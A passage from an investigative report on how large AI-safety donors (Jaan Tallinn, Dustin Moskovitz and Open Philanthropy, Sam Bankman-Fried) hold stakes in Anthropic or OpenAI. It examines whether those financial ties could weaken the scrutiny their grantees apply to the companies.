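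The method is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. These estimates, called marginal utility functions, usually fall as a group gets more money. For example, a recommender with $200,000 to allocate might value the first $100,000 for a watchdog group at 10 points per dollar, the next $100,000 at 4, and any funding for a university laboratory at 6. The software would then give the first $100,000 to the watchdog group and the remaining $100,000 to the laboratory.

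The recommenders then discuss the applicants and revise their numbers. Meanwhile, Tallinn sets a similar function for each recommender, which expresses how much he values letting that person allocate another dollar. The software combines all of this into a proposed set of grants, which Tallinn can adjust.

One enthusiastic recommender can get a group funded even if all the others think it is useless. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on the "Freedom" track, one of two specialised panels. The six recommenders on the main track gave the other $46,000. Two of those six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, and SFF bars recommenders from funding groups where they have a conflict of interest.

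This method makes it hard for a recommender who likes Anthropic to block a grant to one of its critics. It doesn't prevent Tallinn from doing so, because he can trust some recommenders more than others and change the final amounts. The published figures already include his changes, so outsiders can't see whether he has ever cut a grant that his advisers wanted. He also sets the goal, since recommenders are supposed to pursue survival and flourishing as the funder understands them. In at least one earlier round, he made himself available to answer their questions.

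Tallinn's choice of recommenders in 2025 does not look like an attempt to protect his Anthropic shares. One of them, Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose proposals would end Anthropic's main business if they were adopted.

### How much SFF gives, and to whom

In his annual accounts, Tallinn reported funding about $44 million of grants in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, through SFF and other channels. He had promised in 2020 to give a minimum amount each year, tied to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. His giving in those years therefore did not depend on Anthropic's share price, although his wealth increasingly did.

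The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $34.3 million in its 2025 round, above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $29 million of this went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). SFF said it planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026 and had added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

Several of the larger grants in 2025 went to groups that test or grade AI companies, or campaign to restrict them.

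| Grantee | What it does | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depends on other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Polls the public and argues for regulation | $1,635,000 | None |
| MIRI | Campaigns to halt work on superhuman AI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| METR | Tests models and reviews companies' risk assessments | $548,000 | $428,000 |
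| Encode | Lobbies for AI safety laws | $516,000 | None |
| AI Lab Watch | Grades AI companies on safety | $371,000 | None |
| SaferAI | Rates companies' risk management | $311,000 | $111,000 |

These seven groups account for $6.1 million, or about 18 per cent of the round. Much of the rest went to technical research, policy institutes, forecasting and protection against engineered diseases. Tallinn is clearly willing to fund scrutiny of AI companies, but the grants alone can't show whether the seven groups are as critical of Anthropic as of its competitors.

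In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode to look for funding from Musk. That year, SFF publicly listed a grant to Encode from Jaan Tallinn, a large shareholder in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. OpenAI could reasonably point this out, but the grant is weak evidence that Encode works for Anthropic. The safety laws Encode supports also apply to Anthropic, and SFF's three Freedom recommenders recommended almost all of the grant money.

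The last column of the table shows matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025. Tallinn pays these only if a group raises money from other people, at a rate set in advance. At a rate of one to one, METR would have to raise $428,000 elsewhere to collect its full pledge. SFF says one aim is to make its grantees more independent. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists groups that could use more than Tallinn gave, so that other donors can fund them. A donor who wanted control over his grantees would have little reason to offer matching pledges or publish such a list.

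### His fortune after the listing

Estonian journalists have published the most detailed estimates of Tallinn's wealth. In September 2026 the business newspaper Äripäev (2026) put it at more than €10 billion, most of it in Anthropic. Anthropic's IPO raised the estimate to €15.5 billion (about $17.6 billion), according to Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026). Faisal's *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (2026) values the Anthropic stake alone at about $18 billion, but the origin of that figure is uncertain. If it is about right, Tallinn owns a little over 1 per cent of the company.

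A 1 per cent rise in Anthropic's share price would then add about $180 million to the value of his stake, five times what SFF gave away in 2025. It is unclear how much of the stake he intends to donate, or when. Selling it would make his grants easier to defend and free up far more money than SFF has ever distributed.

### The call for a halt

Tallinn had given up on his original strategy by 2023. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, after Anthropic and other laboratories he had backed did not sign FLI's pause letter. Anthropic said it does not sign petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building frontier models. He wanted governments to cap the computing power companies may use to train them.

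In December 2026, Tallinn told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people lose control of AI, as Dina reported, and called for a moratorium on training new models. Under his proposal, people could keep using existing models while they prepared more carefully for the next steps, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

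Such a halt might not cost him money. Anthropic could keep selling Claude, one of the best models available, without spending heavily on training its successors, and competitors that are behind could not catch up. The BBC noted that some critics see the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and others see the industry's warnings as advertising. Still, a long halt would probably wipe out a good part of Anthropic's market value, even if its costs fell.

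Calling for a moratorium also puts little of Tallinn's wealth at risk while no government seems likely to impose one. He keeps his shares, and if nobody listens to him he will probably get richer. His long record is therefore better evidence of whether the money affects his views than any single interview. He supported a pause in 2023, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value, and his demands have become stricter as his stake has grown, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the money were softening his views.

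A worldwide halt would treat every company alike, so Tallinn's support for one is weak evidence of whether he favours Anthropic over its rivals. His answer to a BBC interview question about governments' response is more useful evidence. He called the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models a step in the right direction. He said this within weeks of the listing, although he is an investor in the company.

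## Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving and their links to OpenAI and Anthropic

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year. The money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy to research and recommend its grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. The personal ties of Open Philanthropy's staff therefore matter as well as the couple's investments.

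OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a broader grant that OpenAI could spend on anything (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

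Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. It wanted to be close to a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria. It argued that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up well. Tallinn bought shares in AI companies for a similar reason, but Open Philanthropy got a board seat and no equity.

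The grant was also large for OpenAI. OpenAI says the nonprofit received roughly $135 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy gave more than a fifth of the total, and perhaps two-thirds as much as Musk did.

Some people in effective altruism later asked whether the grant had helped to start a race. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had gone back to messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively zero. The commenter thought the most likely effect of refusing the grant was that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and its for-profit company. Other early donors might also have given more. Someone else replied that the question should be whether the grant helped OpenAI impress Microsoft enough to get $1 billion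 before its money ran out, rather than whether OpenAI would have survived without it. The $30 million may have helped it get that far. Separating survival from success seems right, but nobody can test what would have happened in those two years without the grant.

### The relationships behind the grant

Open Philanthropy listed a few personal relationships near the end of the write-up. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

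The reasoning for the grant makes these ties look more serious. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best laboratories to work with "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. But it also talked to other AI laboratories and to safety groups, and OpenAI's importance was clear in 2017 without inside advice. The advisers' influence is harder to rule out on questions an outsider couldn't easily answer, such as whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted. Open Philanthropy wrote that those leaders appeared to be "highly value-aligned with us". It also let OpenAI's staff review the write-up before publication.

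The head of a funder recommended $30 million for the employer of his housemates and future brother-in-law. This was a conflict of interest whether or not anyone in the group owned shares.

This information is public only because Open Philanthropy disclosed it. In August 2017, five months after the grant, the organization generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It had come to think that some of them intruded needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important for understanding a grant, which probably explains why the OpenAI disclosure is still available.

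Open Philanthropy kept a separate policy for handling conflicts internally, so the change doesn't mean it stopped managing them. But the lack of a disclosed relationship for a later grant is little evidence that none existed. The change also came before the ties to Anthropic, which involve much more money.

### How the partnership ended

While Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board, both Amodei siblings became vice-presidents of the company, so he was helping to oversee an organisation that his wife and brother-in-law helped to run. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019. The grant ended in 2020, and Open Philanthropy did not renew it.

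At the end of 2020, the Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Less than four years earlier, Open Philanthropy had vouched for the leadership's values. It may have made an honest mistake, or the leaders may have changed, but a funder with fewer friends at OpenAI might have been warier.

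Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). By then his wife was president of Anthropic, a competitor, so he probably could not have stayed. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board later that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors removed Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

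Open Philanthropy had said it would judge the partnership by whether it led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Judging by the public record, the board seat let the funder observe the company for about four years but gave it little lasting control, though Karnofsky may have had unreported achievements. Tallinn's time on DeepMind's board had much the same result.

### The people who link the funder to Anthropic

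Anthropic's chief executive had advised Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic's president had married Open Philanthropy's head. Several other people have since worked for both organisations.

| Person | At Open Philanthropy | At OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Technical adviser in 2017 | OpenAI researcher, later a vice-president; Anthropic's chief executive since 2021 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder; helped to lead it until 2023 | OpenAI director, 2017–2021; Anthropic employee since 2025 |
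| Luke Muehlhauser | Runs grantmaking on AI policy | Anthropic director from about 2021 to May 2024 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher, 2019–2025 | Anthropic employee since November 2025 |

Muehlhauser's position was the most awkward for grantees. For about three years he ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants while serving as a director of Anthropic, which gave him a legal duty to one of the companies that such policies would govern. If a nonprofit had asked him to fund a campaign for a licensing law that Anthropic opposed, he would have had to consider the law's effect on Anthropic as a director, even though a grantmaker should ask only whether the law would reduce the danger.

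Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. That purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop advanced AI responsibly, so Muehlhauser's duties to Anthropic and Open Philanthropy would have clashed less often than if he had been a director of an ordinary company. But a director who believes that Anthropic is good for the world can easily conclude that whatever hurts Anthropic is bad for the world. Muehlhauser may have recused himself from the grants where this mattered, but applicants and readers would not normally have known, because Open Philanthropy no longer disclosed relationships by default.

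Carlsmith's case is much milder. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019 and later led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. The team wrote reports on how soon very powerful AI might arrive, how fast it would then improve, how much it would change the economy and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that the team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who distrusted Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers could follow it and point out mistakes.

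His last day was 31 October 2025, and he was due to start at Anthropic about two weeks later, helping to design Claude's character and the document that describes it. He showed his farewell post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

Carlsmith's main job had been research, so he had less direct power over grantees than Muehlhauser. His best-known work argues that AI systems might seek power and deceive the people who train them, which does little to promote an AI company. The concern is about staff still at the funder. If respected colleagues keep moving to Anthropic, a grants officer may start to see it as a possible next employer and feel reluctant to fund an attack on it. There is also a harmless explanation, which is that few people understand these risks well, and a company that worries about them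 will naturally hire from that small group.

### Karnofsky's answer about his wife's shares

Karnofsky has the largest financial interest in frontier AI companies of anyone who has run Open Philanthropy. From Anthropic's founding in 2021 until he stepped back in 2023, he helped lead the biggest funder of AI safety work while his wife was Anthropic's president. He publicly disclosed that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, where she had earned equity as an employee. Her OpenAI equity did not come from the 2017 grant he arranged, which bought no shares in the company.

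In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy to work on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In an online discussion, someone asked him whether the move made the conflict of interest worse. The questioner guessed that he might be among the ten people in the world with the most money to lose if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as selling the shares.

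Karnofsky replied that his wife had no current plan to sell all of her equity, although she might sell or donate it in future. He gave three reasons: the decision was hers; the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how Anthropic was governed; and selling would hardly reduce the conflict, since he could not claim to be impartial about a company while married to its president. He added that his new job gave him no authority over grants, and that readers would have to decide how far to discount his arguments.

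He also said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he argued for would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect. He did not expect this to reassure everyone.

The third reason is the strongest. A man whose wife had sold every share would still want her company to do well and would hate to see it disgraced. But the money matters too. Even if she keeps her pledge to give away 80 per cent, the household would keep shares worth about $4 billion. Most people would say that a judge married to a company's president has a conflict of interest, and they would worry more if the couple also held $4 billion of its shares.

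The argument about votes has weakened since he made it. Anthropic told investors that the founders' majority of the general vote now comes from their one special share, which they hold through a jointly owned company. Daniela Amodei, who now also chairs the board, could therefore presumably sell ordinary shares without weakening the founders' control of the company, unless their private agreement requires her to keep a minimum.

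In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his work includes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. This made his position simpler in one way, because he now speaks as an employee and is unlikely to be mistaken for an independent judge of the company. His position from 2021 to 2023 is harder to assess, because he was married to Anthropic's president while he had a large say over grants.

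### Moskovitz's stake and where it went

Moskovitz's fortune comes mainly from his Facebook shares. He and Tuna have given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in 2025, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Longterm Wiki estimates that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, about 12 per cent of its total giving. This made it the field's largest outside funder.

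Longterm Wiki guesses that Moskovitz invested $20 million to $50 million in Anthropic across its Series A and an earlier round. He was also reportedly a board observer, which would have given him an inside view of a company that his grantees might want to examine.

In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into what reports called a nonprofit vehicle, reportedly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

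The date of the transfer is also vague, which makes it hard to tell what share of Anthropic the stake represented. Longterm Wiki gives November 2025 in one passage and only 2025 in another, and November may just be when the news became widely known. A critic of Anthropic, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), dates the $500 million figure to early 2025. A $500 million stake was about 0.8 per cent of the company in March 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion, but less than 0.3 per cent in September, when it was valued at $183 billion.

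Nolan reported that Anthropic's market value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November 2026. At that valuation, the transferred shares would be worth about $8 billion if the earlier date is right and under $3 billion if the later one is. Both estimates are too high because Anthropic has sold many new shares since 2025, diluting the older ones.

It is also unclear whether the couple transferred their whole stake. Longterm Wiki describes the $500 million as a portion of a larger stake, which it estimates at between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent of Anthropic. The low end matches a complete transfer in early 2025, while the high end would mean that Moskovitz kept most of his shares. This range is so wide that it is little better than a guess, and the couple could settle the question by disclosing the size of their stake.

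Anthropic's prospectus is unlikely to settle the matter. US rules require a company to disclose the holdings of its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. The company need not list an outside investor with 1 per cent unless that investor sells shares in the offering.

The kind of nonprofit also affects how much outsiders can find out. A private foundation has to list its investments and its large donors in a public tax return. If the shares went to a donor-advised fund, the return would cover the whole sponsoring charity and would not link any of its assets to Moskovitz. A social welfare organisation, which unlike a foundation may lobby freely, can keep its donors' names private.

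### What Good Ventures' tax filings show

Critics say Moskovitz put the stock into the Good Ventures Foundation. One of them, posting as Kevin Bass (kevinnbass), wrote in September 2026 that the stock had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He called for Congress to investigate.

Good Ventures is the obvious candidate to hold the shares. Tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* list Tuna as its president, Moskovitz as its secretary and treasurer, and both among its three directors. If Good Ventures does hold the shares, the couple still have a large say over when to sell.

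The returns that ProPublica summarises cannot confirm this. The latest Form 990-PF, the annual return for private foundations, covers the year to June 2024, before any of the suggested dates for the transfer. ProPublica's summary also gives totals without naming the companies whose shares Good Ventures owns. In the June 2024 return, Good Ventures had $7.94 billion in assets. It paid out $377 million for charitable purposes that year and received $801 million in contributions, compared with $1.91 billion the year before.

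There seems to be a later filing. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page on a website for fundraisers, lists unexplained figures of $10.1 billion, $2.6 billion and $369.1 million. These are probably assets, revenue and spending for the following year, since $7.94 billion plus $2.6 billion minus $0.37 billion is $10.17 billion. Kindora labels the filing 2026, but its grants include money for a training programme's winter 2024–25 class, which would better fit the year to June 2025.

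If that reading is correct, Good Ventures took in much more than usual in the year when Bass thinks the transfer happened. Its $2.6 billion of revenue could include a $500 million gift of Anthropic shares, but it could also include a gift of Facebook shares or cash. The full return should show which it was, because a private foundation must describe large gifts of property and attach a list of its investments. However, a holding company with an uninformative name could still conceal what the foundation owned.

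Bass's claim about the size of the holding can be roughly checked. At $500 million, the shares would have been 5 per cent of the foundation's $10.1 billion in assets. If they grew to $7.7 billion and everything else stayed the same, they would be about 45 per cent, and a higher share price or a bad year for the other investments could push them over half. If the transfer happened in the autumn of 2025, the proportion would be much lower. The claim that Anthropic dominates Good Ventures is therefore plausible, but it depends on who received the shares and when, which nobody has confirmed.

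Bass is much less convincing when he then argues that groups that depend on this money, above all the model evaluator METR, cannot let Anthropic fail because their funders would collapse with it. Going by the foundation's accounts, Good Ventures would still have around $9.6 billion without any Anthropic shares. That would cover payments at its 2024 rate for 25 years even if its investments earned nothing, so it could keep supporting existing grantees.

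An extra $7 billion or so could pay for many new grants, so people who hope for one have some reason to want Anthropic's shares to keep rising. This incentive is real but fairly diffuse. A researcher who writes a harsh report about Claude will not noticeably change the foundation's budget, but the report could make her reputation.

### The call to slow down

In November 2026, the month Anthropic went public, Moskovitz said that it and other AI companies should slow down. By then some prominent safety researchers had turned against Anthropic. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

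His earlier public positions had carried little risk for him as an investor. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but Dario Amodei and Altman signed it too, and it caused their companies no difficulty. He has also argued for testing advanced models before release, which Anthropic already does. Asking the company to slow down in the month when it was selling shares to the public is riskier for an investor.

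How much the statement could cost Moskovitz depends on facts that he and Tuna have kept private. If they transferred their whole stake, a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce what they can give away but not their own wealth. If they kept a large part, his statement could have lowered the value of his own shares. Like Tallinn's call for a halt, the statement covered every company, so it is weak evidence about whether he favours Anthropic.

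Grantees that want to call for limits on Anthropic no longer have to guess whether Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, would find the idea offensive. Reports that he also tried to have the listing delayed are unconfirmed. If they are true, he was willing to put private pressure on the company when its investors had the most to gain.

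## Sam Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic and the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic, about four times the Series A round that Tallinn had led in 2021. In 2022 Bankman-Fried also became one of the largest funders of AI safety work. He paid for the shares and the grants from the same fortune, part of which was stolen from FTX's customers.

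FTX's customers expected to be able to withdraw their deposits at any time. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, and secretly let it use those deposits for trading, investments and gifts. In November 2022 a rush of withdrawals exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customers' accounts, as Grigera Naón recounts in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026). A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and he is serving 25 years in prison. He still says he is innocent, and his lawyers are contesting an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to McKay's *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* (2026).

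It is less clear how much of the Anthropic investment was customers' money. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) describes the entire $500 million as customer deposits. Grigera Naón writes more cautiously that Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' money for "numerous other bets" at the time. Alameda mixed deposits with loans and trading profits, so any exact split would depend on the accounting method.

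### The Series B round

Grigera Naón reports that mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and that both men were concerned about powerful AI. Alameda committed its money in October 2021, when Anthropic had no product. The money became shares in Anthropic's $580 million Series B, which the company announced on 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Alameda supplied about 86 per cent of the round.

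The five other investors Anthropic named were each either an FTX insider or an existing shareholder. Caroline Ellison ran Alameda and Nishad Singh was FTX's head of engineering; both later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. The others, Tallinn, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had all invested in the Series A, according to the EA Forum's entry on Anthropic.

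Alameda received 44,539,240 preferred shares, or 13.56 per cent of the company, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026). The purchase price works out at $11.23 a share and valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion.

Amodei said in a 2025 magazine profile that he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and sell him only non-voting shares. Bankman-Fried therefore had less formal power over Anthropic than Karnofsky had as a director of OpenAI. But he had supplied about 70 per cent of the $704 million in funding that Anthropic had announced up to then. As a young company likely to need more money, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep its main backer happy even though he could not vote.

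### How the Future Fund gave money away

The FTX Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022 as part of FTX's charitable foundation. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its listed interests included engineered pandemics and, first on the list, AI. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and said it could spend up to $1 billion. One billion dollars is about three times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety from 2017 to 2024.

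Bankman-Fried supplied most of the fund's money, and Ellison and Singh also contributed. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a very small staff. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism, advised it. Avital Balwit, who worked at the fund, later became Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic.

By the end of June 2022 the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. It had found them in three ways:

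| Method | Grants and investments | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chose projects themselves | 25 | $73m |
| Outside "regrantors" recommended projects | 168 | $31m |
| Public call for applications | 69 | $26m |

The public call drew about 1,700 applications, of which roughly one in 25 succeeded. In its more unusual regranting programme, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets to recommend grants from, often $250,000 or more each. Its staff approved most recommendations after a quick check for legal problems and serious risks. Like Tallinn's S-process, this spread decisions over many people, and a regrantor who disliked Anthropic could probably have funded one of its critics. But more than half of the money went to 25 projects that the fund's own staff had picked.

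The FTX Future Fund's AI grants included about $6.5 million for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, and $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, received $1.5 million for work on alignment theory. In September 2022 the fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The fund collapsed before awarding them, and Open Philanthropy later ran a smaller version of the contest.

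### What grantees lost

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead, MacAskill and their colleagues resigned. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many promised grants, and that they had fundamental questions about the honesty of the business that funded it.

Some groups had already hired people or signed leases based on those promises. Nobody has published a full list of the unpaid grants, so the total loss is unknown. FTX's creditors might also demand money back from grantees that had already received it.

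Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose Future Fund grants had fallen through, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to review urgent requests quickly. Their main donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, had also invested in Anthropic, so a safety group that lost its grant from one Anthropic shareholder was likely to apply to another. Funding was also harder to get because Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much less money the field now had.

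Relying on a single fortune is risky even without fraud. A crash in cryptocurrency prices could also have stopped the Future Fund's grants, though it would not have put past grants at risk of being clawed back. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and has donated to Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from shares that Anthropic's employees had earned legitimately.

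### How the bankruptcy estate recovered grants

A bankruptcy estate is the pool of property that administrators collect and divide among a failed company's creditors. US law lets administrators cancel a "fraudulent transfer" the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and state laws often allow a longer period. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months when FTX filed, so all of its grants fell within the two years.

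A transfer can be fraudulent even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Administrators can show either that the company intended to cheat its creditors or that it was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. The second test does not depend on anyone's intentions, and charitable grants are vulnerable under it because the donor gets no money or property for them. The law protects many ordinary donations to charity, but only those made by individuals, and much of FTX's giving had passed through companies.

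Anthropic was in a much better position than the nonprofits. It had also taken $500 million from Alameda, but had given shares in exchange. The administrators could sell those shares, so Anthropic kept the cash, much of which it had presumably already spent. A safety group that had spent its grant on salaries could repay it only with money from other donors.

The largest known recovery from this circle came from Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar projects. They agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

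In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court to make the Center for AI Safety hand over records about the $6.5 million it had received from FTX. In 2024, the estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and a related charity over nearly $5 million. Part of that money had paid the deposit on a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone turned into a conference venue. The two sides later settled.

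The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant without waiting for a claim, saying that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of who legally owned it. The centre's model-testing team later became METR.

The estate had until November 2024 to bring most claims. For two years, careful grantees had to choose between spending the money and keeping it in case the administrators wanted it back. Even grantees that the administrators never contacted had to pay for legal advice or accept the risk. Bankman-Fried had no control over the estate's claims, but his crimes disrupted these groups' work more than any demand he could plausibly have made as a donor.

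### The sale of the Anthropic shares

The administrators sold the Anthropic stake in two parts in 2024. In March they agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi fund, bought 16.6 million shares for $500 million, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, bought 3.3 million for $100 million. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street paid the whole $1.34 billion that the estate raised, which is more than 13 times what the firm paid in the March sale.

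Grigera Naón also lists the Ford Foundation among the buyers. It is one of the largest American foundations and funds work on how technology affects society, so the sale of one donor's stake gave a different kind of funder a financial interest in Anthropic.

The remaining 15 million shares sold for $452.2 million. G Squared, a venture capital firm, bought about 4.5 million of them for $135 million, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale*. Some creditors objected that the shares should have gone to benefit FTX's customers. According to CryptoRank's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*, this sale and the earlier one were both at about $30 a share. Together they raised $1.336 billion, $836 million more than Alameda had paid.

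Anthropic split each of its shares into ten on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). After the split, Alameda's original holding would have been 445.4 million shares. Its value depends on which price is used:

| Price | Per share, after the split | Value of 445.4 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda's purchase | $1.12 | $0.5bn |
| Estate's sales in 2024 | $3.00 | $1.3bn |
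| Offer price at the November 2026 listing | $83.00 | $37.0bn |
| Close on the first day of trading | $97.17 | $43.3bn |
| Close on the second day | $88.91 | $39.6bn |

These values need no further correction for dilution, because dilution reduces a holding's fraction of the company but not its number of shares. Alameda's 13.56 per cent had already shrunk to 7.84 per cent by 2024. Anthropic then sold about 1.4 billion new shares in the listing and a private sale alongside it, which cut older stakes by roughly another tenth (Anthropic, 2026). The holding would have been a little over 3 per cent of the company at the first-day valuation of $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). It would have been about 2.5 per cent at the offer-price valuation of $1.5 trillion, which also counts shares that staff may receive later (Inquisitr, *Anthropic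 prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied 7.84 per cent by $1.5 trillion and acknowledged that this ignored dilution from later share issues. The resulting $117.6 billion is more than three times what the shares would have been worth at the offer price.

Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling. With hindsight, the sale cost creditors about $42 billion at the first day's closing price. But the administrators' duty was to repay creditors rather than make a long bet on one private company, and dozens of professional investors had agreed that $30 was a fair price. The later gain also does not excuse the theft. When sentencing Bankman-Fried in 2024, the judge compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and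 wins.

### Why his influence on scrutiny is unknown

If FTX had been honest and survived, Bankman-Fried would probably have had a larger financial interest in Anthropic than any other safety donor, including Anthropic's founders. His stake would have been worth more than twice Tallinn's. Researchers could then have compared what Future Fund grantees published about Anthropic with what other groups published.

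The fund did not last long enough for that comparison. It made grants from spring to November 2022, while Anthropic first released Claude to the public in March 2023 and published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Outside groups had little to test or grade at Anthropic in 2022, so a lack of criticism from the fund's grantees is not a sign of bias. The rejected applications might have shown whether critics of AI companies did worse than other applicants, but the fund did not publish them.

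Those groups' later writing is not useful evidence either, because by the time Anthropic had products and safety rules to criticise, Bankman-Fried had lost his shares and could no longer offer or withhold a grant.

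## The new donors: Anthropic's founders and staff, and the OpenAI Foundation

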